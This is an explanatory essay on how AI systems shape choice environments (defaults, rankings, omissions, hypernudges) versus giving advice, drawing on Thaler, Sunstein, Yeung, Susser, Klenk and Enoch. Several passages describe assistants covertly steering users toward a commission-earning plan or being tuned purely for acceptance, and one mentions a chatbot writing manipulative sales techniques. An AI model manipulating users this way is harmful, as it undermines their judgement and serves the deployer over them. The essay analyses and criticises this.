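# Shaping choice environments and issuing directives: two ways AI influences people

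## What it means to shape a choice and what it means to direct one

AI systems influence people's choices in two broad ways. Some arrange what a person sees. Search engines do this, and so do recommender systems, which pick and order the videos, posts or products on a screen. Others address the person in words, as a chatbot does when someone asks it which laptop to buy. Writers on the ethics of technology disagree about which deserves more worry.

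A *choice environment* consists of the options a person faces, their order and presentation, and what happens if the person does nothing. *Environment-shaping* means influencing people by arranging their choice environment, without telling them what to choose. *Explicit direction* means influencing people through statements to them about what to believe or do, including advice, persuasion and commands.

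### One savings plan, five methods

Take an invented case. Dana has started a new job and must pick one of nine retirement savings plans. Her employer provides an AI assistant to help, and the company that runs the assistant would like her to end up in Plan K. Perhaps K really is the best plan for her, or perhaps K pays the company a commission; the mechanics are the same. The assistant could do any of the following:

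- (a) preselect Plan K, so that Dana gets it unless she changes the form;
- (b) list Plan K first, with nothing ticked;
- (c) show Plan K and three weaker plans, leaving its closest rivals out;
- (d) recommend Plan K with reasons, such as its low fees and the thirty years Dana has until retirement;
- (e) tell her "Take Plan K" and nothing more.

The first three shape Dana's choice environment and the last two direct her.

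Preselecting Plan K makes it the *default*, which Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) define as the option implemented for people who do not actively select one. In savings, the classic setting for defaults, automatic enrolment raised participation in US retirement plans among new hires from 49% to 86%, according to a 2001 study cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). One explanation is the standard view, set out in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), that keeping a preselected option takes no deliberation, so a default can steer people who never stop to think about it.

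Listing Plan K first is *placement*, which means promoting an option only by its position in a list, feed or carousel. Dana can easily read a list of nine to the end. She could in theory look through hundreds of thousands of search engine results, but Karen Yeung (2017) points out in *‘Hypernudge’* that people visit only those on the first page or two. In a list that long, ranking an option low has nearly the same effect as omitting it.

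Friction and timing can also shape a choice. Friction is the effort an option takes. For example, choosing Plan K might take one click, while choosing any other plan requires a printed form. Timing is when a choice or a reminder arrives. Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, describes text messages that prompted US high school students to apply for student aid, with different wording for those who had not begun, those halfway through and those who had finished.

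### Nudges and hypernudges

Many of these tools are called *nudges*, a term the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular in 2008. They define a nudge as a change to a choice environment (they say "choice architecture") that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or significantly changing incentives. They also require that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid, as *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond* (Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, 2015) notes.

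Preselecting Plan K and listing it first both pass this test, since Dana can untick a box or scroll. Leaving out the rival plans is harder to classify. They still exist, and Dana might find them in the staff handbook, but she cannot easily choose a plan she has never heard of. Omission therefore shapes the choice environment without clearly being a nudge, and a defence of nudging that rests on people keeping all their options does not automatically extend to it.

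The word "nudge" also covers some explicit direction. Sunstein counts a sign warning that a river is dangerous to swim in as a nudge, because enough people who read it will stay out. But the sign states a claim to its readers, which makes it explicit direction. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff accept Sunstein's broad usage and sort nudges by whether they trigger a mental shortcut, block one (as a compulsory cooling-off period before a purchase does), or inform. They see little ethical objection to informing people. Most of the dispute has concerned nudges that trigger shortcuts.

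Barton and Grüne-Yanoff also describe a scale of control. Rational persuasion is at the least controlling end because it works through reasons, coercion is at the most controlling end because it works through threats, and nudges fall in between. Explicit direction can be at either end, since it may be a good argument or an order backed by a penalty, so knowing that an influence came in words isn't enough to tell how controlling it was.

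Yeung coined *hypernudge* for nudges that a system personalises and continually updates using data about the person, and Yeung thinks they bypass deliberate judgement. Google Maps, for example, works out a new route as soon as the driver ignores a turn, whereas a speed hump slows every vehicle alike, including ambulances. Mills defines a hypernudge more narrowly, as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. On this account personalisation is not enough, and the student-aid messages do not qualify because they changed only at set intervals and only with the student's progress.

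Mills points out that refusing a hypernudge does not end it. A driver who takes a speed hump fast faces no more pressure from it, but a driver who ignores the navigation keeps getting new prompts. Suppose Dana unticks Plan K. A hypernudging assistant might put K at the top of a shorter list the next day and bring it up again on payday, continuing until she accepts the plan or stops using the assistant.

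### What telling someone involves

An example from Paul Grice, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts*, shows the structural difference between shaping a choice and directing one. Someone secretly leaves Smith's handkerchief at a crime scene so that the police will suspect Smith. The police may well come to suspect him, but nobody has told them anything. Grice holds that a speaker who tells an audience something must intend to produce a belief in them, intend them to recognise that intention, and intend their recognition to help produce the belief. *On Defining Communicative Intentions* quotes John Searle's corollary that a speaker does not fully succeed in telling a hearer something unless the hearer recognises that the speaker is trying to tell him something, and what it is.

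Listing Plan K first can work the way the handkerchief does. Dana may pick the top plan without wondering who put it there or why. "Take Plan K" cannot work on her in that way. If she takes the words for a page heading, or cannot read the language, she has received no direction at all. (Understanding is only the entry condition, of course. She can understand perfectly well and still choose Plan C.)

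Shaping can be done openly. In Grice's second case, Herod presents Salome with the severed head of St John. Herod openly wants her to see that John is dead, but she doesn't have to take his word for it, so Grice does not count this as telling either. Similarly, an assistant might sort the nine plans by fee and label the list with the sorting rule. Dana can see how the plans are ordered, and she still takes nobody's word for which one is best. This matters for *manipulation*, meaning influence that wrongly bypasses or misuses a person's judgement, because philosophers dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden.

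The two also differ in how a person can respond. According to *Speech Acts*, someone who asserts something can be asked "How do you know that?" and must retract the claim if they have no adequate answer. A conjecture requires only some reason, and a guess doesn't require even that. When the assistant recommends Plan K for its low fees, Dana can ask where the figure came from, check it, and complain later if it was false. If a designer just puts K at the top of a list, there is no statement that could be false. Dana can still ask why K comes first, but the designer never committed to answering and can always reply that some plan had to be first.

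Commands need separate treatment, since "Take Plan K" is neither true nor false. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes notes that people say "do this" both to command and to counsel. Someone giving a command expects the hearer to need no reason beyond the speaker's will, while someone giving counsel offers reasons based on the hearer's own benefit. The recommendation with reasons (d) is counsel. The bare instruction (e) has the grammar of a command, but commanding requires authority, and the assistant has none over Dana unless her employer gives it some. The instruction is therefore probably best read as advice with the reasons withheld, and Dana would naturally ask for them.

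Hobbes used the word exhortation, or "counsel vehemently pressed", for persuasion in the looser sense, which uses metaphor and appeals to feeling. He suspected it of serving the speaker, and thought it suited crowds because a single listener can interrupt and examine the reasons. Chatbots do not fit this pairing, because Dana can interrupt hers as often as she likes while the same system talks separately to a very large number of other people.

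It is unclear whether chatbots assert anything. According to an argument described in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), assertion seems to require intention, so if large language models (the systems behind chatbots) have no intentions in the full sense, they produce at most "quasi-assertions". One reply is that there is no clear reason why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. The distinction matters little for the comparison with shaping, because Dana can understand the sentence and dispute it in either case. But a quasi-assertion may lack a speaker who is responsible for it, and then the company would have to answer for it.

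### Where the modes mix

Krijnen and colleagues (2018) argue that people facing a designed choice often ask what the designer believes and intends, and that consumers may read a default as an implicit endorsement. An experiment from 2006 supported that reading, and *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a successful preregistered replication with 602 Americans. Dana may therefore take the ticked box as her employer's advice. She may also suspect that someone earns a commission from it and untick it, and Krijnen and colleagues warn that such inferences can push decisions against the designer's aim. In both cases the default works partly as a directive would, by suggesting what someone wants Dana to do, but nobody has made a statement that she could hold them to.

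Advice can also act as a nudge through its wording. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026), 529 people chose a hotel or an instant coffee from recommendations that already matched their stated preferences. A language model wrote the explanation beside each option. People whose explanations plainly disclosed how sustainable an option was made about the same choices as people who saw no such information, though the plain disclosure improved their opinion of the explanations. When the model framed the same information more pointedly, people picked a sustainable option 69% of the time, and when it mentioned what most other people choose, they did so 67% of the time. Dana could therefore receive honest, checkable reasons for Plan K and still respond mainly to their phrasing.

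For AI, the most important mixture of the two is a chatbot's answer to an open question. If Dana asks which savings plans she should consider and the assistant names three of nine, it has both advised her to consider those three and left the other six off her list. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, call language models "emergent choice architects" for this reason. A shop stocks its shelves from a catalogue and a conventional recommender system ranks an inventory, but a language model composes a short list when the user asks. They call this list a "generated set", and no one has explicitly selected the brands on it.

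The researchers asked six commercial models, with web search switched off, to list up to five brands in each of five product categories. They repeated this 40 times per model and category, producing 1,200 lists. They measured omission by the share of lists in which a brand appeared. To account for placement as well, they used mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/rank over all the lists, counting zero when the brand was absent. Among cordless drills, five brands appeared in every list, but DeWalt consistently ranked highest. Some large brands never appeared, including Craftsman for drills and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets.

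The models had learned these names. When Malthouse and colleagues described realistic shoppers and their needs, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When they borrowed language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. An ordinary customer would be unlikely to write such a request without first researching the market. Dana has the same problem. She can question everything the assistant says about the three plans it named, but to ask about a fourth she has to know that it exists.

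### Consent and oversight

To consent to an influence, Dana has to know of it, understand roughly what it does, and be able to refuse it without much trouble. Knowing that companies use defaults may not be enough; she may also need to know that a company ticked this box for a purpose. The philosopher Luc Bovens, whom Barton and Grüne-Yanoff cite, argues that people can avoid a nudge only if they can see each specific use of it.

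*Oversight* is the ability of outsiders, such as regulators, courts, researchers and the public, to detect an influence and correct it. If the assistant recommended a plan, a saved copy of the recommendation gives investigators much of what they need to detect the influence. If it omitted a plan, they also need to know which plans it could have shown. When the assistant generates the options, there is no inventory to inspect, so investigators have to question it repeatedly and collect its answers.

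Structure alone can't settle whether shaping evades consent and oversight more easily than direction does. It suggests that shaping does, but people read intentions into defaults, and the phrasing of advice can influence them without their noticing.

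## The case for shaping choices

Whoever lays out Dana's form has to put one of the nine plans first, and something will happen to her savings if she never sends it back. The best-known defence of environment-shaping starts from facts like these. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) describes a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. She has to put the food in some order, and she could choose the one that leaves her customers best off, one at random, or the one that makes them as obese as possible. Hardly anyone would defend the random or the malicious order, so Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should pick the helpful one. They call this paternalistic because it steers people for their own good, and libertarian because customers can still choose any dish.

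The argument also depends on people choosing badly often enough for help to be worthwhile. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study in which employees saw the retirement incomes they could expect from three unnamed portfolios, including their own and one that matched their colleagues' median choice. Only 20% preferred their own to the median one. Missing information and inertia each explain some poor choices. When employers match contributions, most employees who have to sign up for a savings plan eventually do, but much later than if they had been enrolled automatically.

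Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi designed a programme, Save More Tomorrow, that puts inertia to work for the saver. Employees agree in advance that their contributions will go up with each pay rise, and after that they need do nothing. At the first company to try it, those who joined went from saving 3.5% to 11.6% in a little over two years. (They had volunteered, so the figure doesn't show what the programme would do for everyone else.)

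The last step in the argument compares shaping choices with issuing commands. A law ordering everyone to save would also bind an employee with urgent debts, who has a good reason not to. Automatic enrolment lets her opt out. Sunstein (2016) argues in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that shaping is also safer when designers are ignorant or self-interested, as some will be, because people can escape a bad default more easily than a bad mandate.

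### What the argument establishes

The case for shaping choices relies heavily on the claim that choice environments are inevitable, but that claim proves less than it seems to. *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* reports that critics accept that some arrangement is unavoidable but reply that this is no argument for shaping people's choices on purpose. According to *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, policy-makers who intervene intentionally take on responsibilities they would not otherwise have.

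The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, compares the claim that choice architecture is inevitable to arguing that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities. Many old cities have a layout that nobody planned. Sunstein uses "choice architecture" broadly enough to include a steep hill or a full moon. Nobody can avoid it in that sense, but it need not be designed to influence choices.

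Thaler and Sunstein reply that leaving things alone is not neutral either. The rule that an employee who does nothing saves nothing looks natural only because it is familiar. An employer could instead make everyone choose, but that has effects too. It produces more enrolment than an opt-in rule and less than automatic enrolment, and it burdens employees who would rather not decide.

Koralus thinks this reply depends on erasing the difference between acting and failing to act. He argues that a liberal government can't erase it because there are many things it must leave alone. This seems right about governments but weaker about software, because the company behind Dana's assistant built the list of plans and can't say it found the list that way. The company can still choose its aim. It could sort the plans by fee and print the sorting rule at the top, or it could test different orders and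 keep whichever puts the most people into Plan K. Both lists will influence Dana, but the company starts from the result it wants only in the second case.

So the inevitability argument shows that designers are answerable for how they arrange choices, but not that they should aim at an outcome. Sunstein partly agrees, accepting in *Misconceptions about nudges* (2018) that some nudging is optional and saying in Verfassungsblog's *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015) that governments must justify each nudge they use.

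The argument also doesn't show who should do the steering. The cafeteria director may be kind, careless or malicious, but the example leaves out the most ordinary commercial motive, selling whatever earns the most. Someone has to decide the order of the nine plans, but that doesn't mean it should be a company that collects a commission on one of them.

The premise that people keep every option is true of a default, but it is in tension with the premise about inertia. Defaults work largely because many people never get round to changing them, and an opt-out protects those people least. The right to opt out is therefore less reassuring when inertia is stronger. Koralus notes that someone who never looks at the paperwork can get the full choice back only by spending time and attention on it.

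The comparison with commands shows why a default may be better than an order, but not that a default is better than advice, which Dana can ignore by doing nothing. AI assistants seldom have the authority to command anyone, so the relevant comparison for them is usually between a default and a recommendation, and freedom of choice gives the default no advantage there. A default might still be preferable because it reaches people who would never act on advice, though that depends on how strongly defaults influence people.

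### Educative and architectural nudges

In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein divides nudges into two kinds. *Educative* nudges, such as labels, warnings and reminders, give people information. *Architectural* nudges, such as automatic enrolment or the layout of a shop or website, change the setting in which people choose.

Most educative nudges, like the warning sign at the river, give explicit direction, so Sunstein's defence of nudging is partly a defence of telling people things. He answers his critics effectively by pointing out that nudges vary so widely that an objection to defaults may not apply to warnings at all. But for the same reason, showing that a calorie label is unobjectionable doesn't show that a preselected pension is too.

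Critics object mainly to the architectural kind. The objection from autonomy rests on the fact that a default, unlike a warning, need not give people anything to weigh. Sunstein reports that opponents of paternalism also complain that defaults ignore the differences between people. Some of these opponents prefer "boosts", which train general abilities. They would rather teach Dana about finance than enrol her by default.

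The public seems to draw the line elsewhere, objecting to particular uses of choice architecture more than to choice architecture itself. Sunstein discusses a survey in which Hagman and colleagues described eight nudges to 952 Swedes and Americans. Six had majority support in both countries, including a cafeteria that put healthy food at eye level and sweets behind the counter, which 76.4% of the Americans accepted. Most Americans rejected the other two, both defaults, one presuming consent to organ donation and the other adding a carbon fee to the price of a flight. More than 60% of Swedes supported each. Sunstein thinks people object when a designer uses their inertia to bring about a result that may cost them money or trouble their conscience.

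Educative nudges can improve choices on average while doing little for the people who need them and annoying everyone else. This weakness is the starting point for Sunstein's work on AI. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than those without it, whom the labels are meant to help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them.

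### Choice engines

Sunstein's remedy is AI systems that treat different people differently, which he proposed in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed at length in *Brave New World?* (2025). A *choice engine* takes information from a person about their situation and preferences and recommends one or more options. Someone shopping for a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours, and get a short list.

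The more ambitious engines would also correct for biases such as present bias, the tendency to give future costs too little weight. Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. An engine could ask buyers what matters to them in a car, add up the running costs over several years and rank the results as Good, Better and Best. Buyers could ask to see other cars, and could choose between a "Keep It Simple" version and a "Tell Me Everything" version. On this account, buyers keep their autonomy because they supply the values and can refuse the answer, while the engine supplies only the facts and arithmetic they would have neglected.

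The difficulty is knowing what the buyer has neglected. Sunstein also cites research in which buyers paid close attention to fuel costs. A choice engine designed on the assumption that buyers neglect those costs would sometimes treat a real preference as a mistake.

Choice engines also differ in how paternalistic they are. A mild one offers a menu. A moderately paternalistic one puts obstacles in front of disfavoured choices, such as extra clicks or an "are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic one might forbid every pension plan except the one it rates best, so a system can be called a "choice engine" and still leave the user no choice.

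Even a mild choice engine gives advice and leaves out some options, as does any chatbot that answers with a short list. Much of the case for choice engines is therefore a case for good advice.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects the proposal to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that individuals know their own circumstances better than officials do. Sunstein argues that engines can respect this freedom, especially by personalising what they offer, while also helping people avoid harming their future selves and others.

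Sunstein openly acknowledges the dangers. An engine may be coarse, relying on a few cues such as age and income. It may have biases, either copied from humans or its own. And its designers may want people's money or time, in which case they could use its information about someone's weaknesses to exploit those weaknesses instead of correcting them. Sunstein once asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars. It produced ten techniques, including placing a decoy model beside the target car to make the target look like good value, along with remarks about ethics that a seller could easily ignore.

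He wants the law to restrict hidden fees and "dominated" options, which are worse than an alternative in some respect and better in none. *Liberal AI* adds that illiberal AI is already in place.

Some evidence supports the worry about coarseness. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), AI agents that chose on people's behalf made less distinctive and less diverse choices than people made for themselves. Personalising the agents made their choices more distinctive but less diverse. An engine that leaves the decision to its user might do better, but personalisation doesn't automatically preserve the differences between people that Sunstein wants to respect.

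### When the engine is usually right

In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord accepts nearly all of Sunstein's case but still objects. He argues that if the engine is honest, accurate and easy to refuse, it will be right so often that overriding it "starts to feel like pride", and people will stop doing it. McCord draws on a different side of Mill, who thought that judgement, like a muscle, grows only with use. Handing over one car purchase does no harm, but after a decade of handing over every important decision, a person who still has the right to opt out may lack the judgement to use it well. Over that time the engine has also been classifying some of their wishes as biases, so their idea of a good choice drifts towards the one the engine applies.

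As evidence, McCord cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams taken without it. This is a real drawback of delegation, but the students were in school to learn the skill they delegated. The study offers little evidence about choosing a pension, which many people don't want to become good at.

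That is close to Sunstein's best answer. He distinguishes choosing from choosing whether to choose, which he calls second-order agency. If Dana would rather leave her pension decisions to an engine, that is her choice, and making her study fund fees for the sake of her character would be the paternalistic course. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* addresses the question of who decides what counts as a bias. It proposes looking at what people choose when they are informed, when they choose actively, when they are free of a particular bias, and when they see the whole picture. Experiments can settle some of these questions.

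This second answer gets weaker as engines spread. Thaler and Sunstein saw in 2003 that a designer can't always pick a default by asking what most people choose, since what they choose may depend on the default. Choice engines face the same problem. If informed and active car buyers have all used engines for ten years, their choices partly reflect the engines' earlier advice, and researchers would need to find people who hadn't used them. Low opt-out rates, which Thaler and Sunstein treat as a sign that people are content, won't resolve this, because McCord's deferential user would not opt out either.

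Koralus wants to change the assistant's role to that of a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the main questions about a subject and leaves the conclusion to them. The goal is what he calls *erotetic equilibrium* ("erotetic" means having to do with questions), in which a person would keep their judgement after considering a suitable range of further questions. He gives the example of a hurried customer on a food delivery app who would normally order fish and vegetables and would stand by that choice on reflection. A banner showing the most popular dishes sets off a fear of missing out, and the customer orders something they would have rejected after a minute's thought. All the options are still available, but the banner has replaced a stable judgement with an unstable one.

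Such an assistant might ask Dana whether she will need the money before she retires and whether she has compared the fees. If she then picks Plan C, the assistant has done its job. Koralus also requires that users own their systems, that their deliberations stay private, and that rival systems compete for users.

He has two further reasons for preferring inquiry to personalised nudges. When everyone gets a different nudge, the public has no shared experience to object to. Steering can also leave people unprepared for change. When employers offered final-salary pensions, people could sensibly take whatever their employer provided without much thought, but that habit hurt them when those pensions disappeared.

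Sunstein could reply that a tutor is also a choice architect, because somebody selects and orders the questions. Koralus accepts that the tutor's own views guide the selection and that a question can manipulate. His safeguard requires the system to aim at the user's own equilibrium, which is close to Sunstein's standard that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Still, a tutor can succeed whichever plan Dana picks, while a default meant to put her in Plan K fails if she picks another plan.

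Inquiry also takes time. Koralus agrees that nobody can question everything and does not reject all defaults, so much of the disagreement is about which decisions deserve the effort. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein's test is to weigh the burden of deciding against the harm of deciding wrongly. By that test, Dana can keep her printer's default paper size, but it is probably worth asking a few questions about a pension she will live with for thirty years.

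## The case that shaping bypasses a person's judgement

Defenders of nudging point out that Dana can still pick any of the nine plans. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept this but think it is a weaker defence than it seems. Their 2010 essay *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, quoted at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), distinguishes two meanings of "liberty". One is freedom in a narrow sense, the range of options a person has. The other is autonomy, the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation. A default can reduce people's autonomy even though it hardly changes their options.

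They compare two employers. One sets up a voluntary savings plan, and her staff save more mainly because they now have a plan to save in. The other identifies flaws in how her staff make decisions and designs a plan that uses those flaws to raise their contributions. Both groups may retire on similar pensions. But the first employer added an option, while the second pushed people towards one, so the second group's choices reflect their employer's tactics as well as their own view of the alternatives.

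A driver who wears a seat belt only to avoid a fine has had her choice narrowed, but she knows what the law requires and decides to comply. Suppose that subliminal messages worked, and that a government briefly flashed "Brush your teeth!" during evening television. Viewers who brushed more often would have lost no options and faced no penalty, but they wouldn't have decided anything in response to the message, because they never knew about it. Hausman and Welch think such messages could threaten liberty more than the fine does, partly because they are so open to abuse. They conclude that attempts to undermine people's control over their deliberation are "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion" (quoted in Gingerich, 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*).

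That conclusion covers only influence that undermines deliberation. The toothbrushing message does so by stipulation, but Dana can see a ticked box. The example shows that covert shaping can be worse than an open order, but not how closely any particular default or ranking resembles a subliminal message.

Hausman and Welch also limit their objection. They accept shaping that nobody can avoid, and measures that counteract a bias without favouring any option, such as cooling-off periods. They worry less about shaping that replaces one distortion with another of the same size than about shaping that makes people's reasoning worse. But they think that even someone who only replaces one distortion with another imposes their will on another person if they do it on purpose.

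They think the charge mostly doesn't apply to persuasion, though they concede that a persuader may succeed through a soft smile or an air of authority rather than a sound argument. They still see a large difference in aim and attitude. A persuader offers facts and valid arguments, while someone who exploits inattention wants the other person to make a choice that person does not judge best. But this contrast is between honest influence and exploitation, which is not the contrast they began with, and exploitation can take the form of a sentence as easily as a list. If a company tunes its assistant's wording until as many people as possible accept Plan K, using words does not excuse it.

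### Choice environments that respond

Nudges succeed or fail across whole populations, which Gingerich gives as one reason to think they don't engage individual reasoning. An employer who changes the default health plan because most staff would prefer the new one isn't targeting anyone in particular, and the policy can work whether or not a given employee keeps the default.

Software removes much of this reassurance. A hypernudge responds to the individual. According to Yeung, it also responds to trends across all users and sends data back to the designer, who can use it for other purposes. The designer can therefore target both individuals and the whole user base. A single hypernudge from Facebook can affect millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time.

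Yeung distinguishes two complaints about shaping. The first is that a company may steer people for its own ends, as when Google ranks search results in ways that promote its own applications. This complaint applies equally to an assistant that recommends Plan K for the commission. The second is specific to shaping and applies even when the purpose is good. Many nudges exploit cognitive weaknesses, which critics, including Yeung, see as a kind of deception that shows contempt for people's ability to reason about their own affairs.

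Gingerich suggests that nudges are also harder to detect than coercion or rational persuasion. If a hospital has attractive stairs in an obvious place, more visitors will walk, and few will see a policy behind it. Someone who ends up with a bad default may blame themselves for never filling in the form. Experiments can check how often people notice an influence, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect that they will often miss it.

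In *Invisible Influence*, Susser imagines a cafeteria that rearranges itself for each person who walks in, as websites do all the time. Susser then draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's observation that someone hammering pays attention to the nail and notices the hammer only when it stops working. The design theorist Don Norman made this a principle of good design. Once people know an app well, they pay attention to the products or messages it shows them and stop noticing how the app arranges those products or messages.

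One of Susser's examples is the ride-hailing company Uber, which used to show its drivers a coloured map of busy areas with the exact extra pay on offer. In October 2015 it kept the colours but removed the figures. Drivers who had learned what the colours meant could keep following them, though Uber no longer promised a particular sum. Susser wants designers to deliberately make their systems somewhat less smooth so that users notice the system influencing them.

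Part of this argument does not apply to a chatbot's recommendation, because the user reads the recommendation directly. But the user does not see the process that produced it, and someone who has relied on an assistant for years may give little thought to why it recommended Plan K.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) make hiddenness the defining feature of manipulation. They imagine a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. She could argue that long summer evenings bring in more customers, offer overtime pay, or threaten to sack anyone who goes home. The threat leaves the team no acceptable alternative, but it is as open as the argument and the pay. The staff understand what she is doing, and if asked later why they stayed, they can say they had to. Manipulated people can't give such an answer,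 because they weren't aware of the influence on them.

On this account, manipulation need not involve falsehood and can even lead someone to a better decision, though Susser and colleagues think it still does real harm that any benefits must outweigh. Suppose a woman who loves martinis plans an evening of drinking that she herself thinks unwise. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, without telling her why, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation because the friends steered her secretly. If the friends had instead kept putting martinis in front of her until she gave in, they would have tempted her openly and the decision would still have been hers.

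Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too hard to define. For example, a graphic warning on a cigarette packet doesn't explain the psychology that makes it work, so its influence could count as hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on reasonable assumptions, and that smokers can guess roughly why the picture is there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the picture so that smokers would take up drinking instead. The same test works for rankings. Dana will probably assume that her assistant orders the plans by how well they suit her. If it orders them by commission, the influence is hidden even though all nine plans are on the screen.

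The calorie articles also show that this definition doesn't favour direction over shaping. The articles are true, but the friends still use them to manipulate. Susser and colleagues have similar doubts about a message in which Minnesota told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, because the message was true but its purpose may have been hidden. A chatbot can hide a purpose at least as well as a list can.

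In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk denies that manipulation must be hidden. In one of his cases, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one openly urges the other, a recovering alcoholic, to drink, hoping for a relapse.

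Susser and colleagues answer that in such cases the victim was coerced if she couldn't resist, and acted on bad reasons if she could. Klenk sees the appeal of using secrecy as the test, since without it manipulation is hard to distinguish from coercion. But the answer seems true only by definition. The father didn't force his daughter, and saying only that she acted on a bad reason leaves out what he did to her.

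Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. In the promotion case, the rival cares whether the pressure works but not whether it gives the colleague any good reason to drink. If this is right, printing the sorting rule above the list isn't enough to show that a company isn't manipulating people. Directives can be manipulative too, since both of Klenk's cases consist largely of talk. A company that trained its system only on whether people accept Plan K would be careless in this way whether the system learned to reorder a list or to rephrase a recommendation.

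### Having the say and living by one's values

David Enoch (2024), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, asks what could be wrong with a nudge that is open, well meant and easy to refuse. His answer relies on two values, *sovereignty* (having the say over what happens) and *non-alienation* (living in line with one's own deep commitments). A person can have either without the other. If Enoch is committed to a diet but gives in to a dessert, he decides what happens but goes against his commitment. If his son takes the plate away while he protests, Enoch sticks to his diet without having the say.

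A nudge can leave both values intact. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting, and that the owner of his usual cafeteria places the bacon away from eye level to help him. He could still take it with no extra burden, so he keeps his sovereignty. He doesn't take it, so he lives by his commitments. Yet Enoch thinks the right connection between the two is missing. If he had looked at the bacon and resisted it, he would have lived by his commitments *because* the decision was his. Instead, a good explanation of why he didn't eat bacon has to mention the cafeteria owner. He compares this to an archer who shoots with skill but hits the target by a fluke.

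The diagnosis applies to a ranking. Suppose Dana has always wanted low fees but knows that impressive past returns distract her. The assistant has noticed this weakness, so it puts Plan K, which has the lowest fees, at the top of the list, and she takes it after a quick glance. She could have scrolled down, and K is the plan that best fits her values, but the best explanation for her choice is that K was at the top. If she had asked the assistant to sort the plans by fee, K would have been in the same position and she would have made the same choice, but K would have been first because of something she cares about. More of the choice would then have come from her, even if the screen looked identical.

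Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The more a nudge explains what people do, the less their own judgement explains it, and if almost everyone keeps a default, their judgement explains very little. The size of the effect therefore matters morally, and researchers can measure it. Enoch thinks that even a nudge announced by a sign reduces autonomy somewhat, although less than a concealed one does. He doesn't conclude that all nudging is wrong.

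The argument is weakest in its use of the word "because". Every choice has countless causes, and Enoch needs the position of the bacon to count as part of the explanation but not the temperature of the room. He relies on salience, or what a good explanation would mention in the context, and admits that this is neither simple nor uncontroversial. A cause is often salient because the designer intended it. If the bacon had ended up below eye level for no particular reason, few people would mention it.

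This is harder to judge when software has learned the ranking, because perhaps nobody intended Dana to choose K. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intention, so such a ranking might not count as manipulation on their definition. Enoch allows for "structural" nudges that nobody planned. This is partly why he rejects the idea, which he attributes to Hausman and Welch, that the nudger becomes the author of the nudged person's action. With a structural nudge, nobody else is the author of the choice, but the person's own say may still fail to explain it.

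Speech can weaken the connection too. Enoch describes an employer who gives his staff all the relevant reasons to save more, but uses a deep voice because he expects people to trust it. If they save more, he has partly persuaded and partly nudged them. A teacher's jokes or attractive slides work the same way, so people seldom make a fully autonomous choice. Enoch does not object when someone seeks expert advice and then decides for herself. But if Dana obeys a bare "Take Plan K" without any reason to trust the assistant, her own values may explain her choice no better than if she had picked the first option listed.

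### Reasoning well from a designed list

Unlike Enoch's diagnosis, Hausman and Welch's objection to exploiting flaws in judgement depends on nudged people reasoning badly. Parmer (2023) challenges that assumption in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*. Parmer argues that nudges work through heuristics, simple rules for deciding using only some of the available information. One such rule is to take the first option that is good enough. Another, which may explain the power of defaults, is to do nothing if you can't make an informed decision.

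These can be good rules, since nobody has the time or memory to weigh everything. Keeping a default is sensible when an expert chose it as an implicit recommendation. Parmer thinks nudged people reason well if the rule suits the situation and they can drop it when they see a reason to. Parmer knows of no direct test of whether people do drop such rules.

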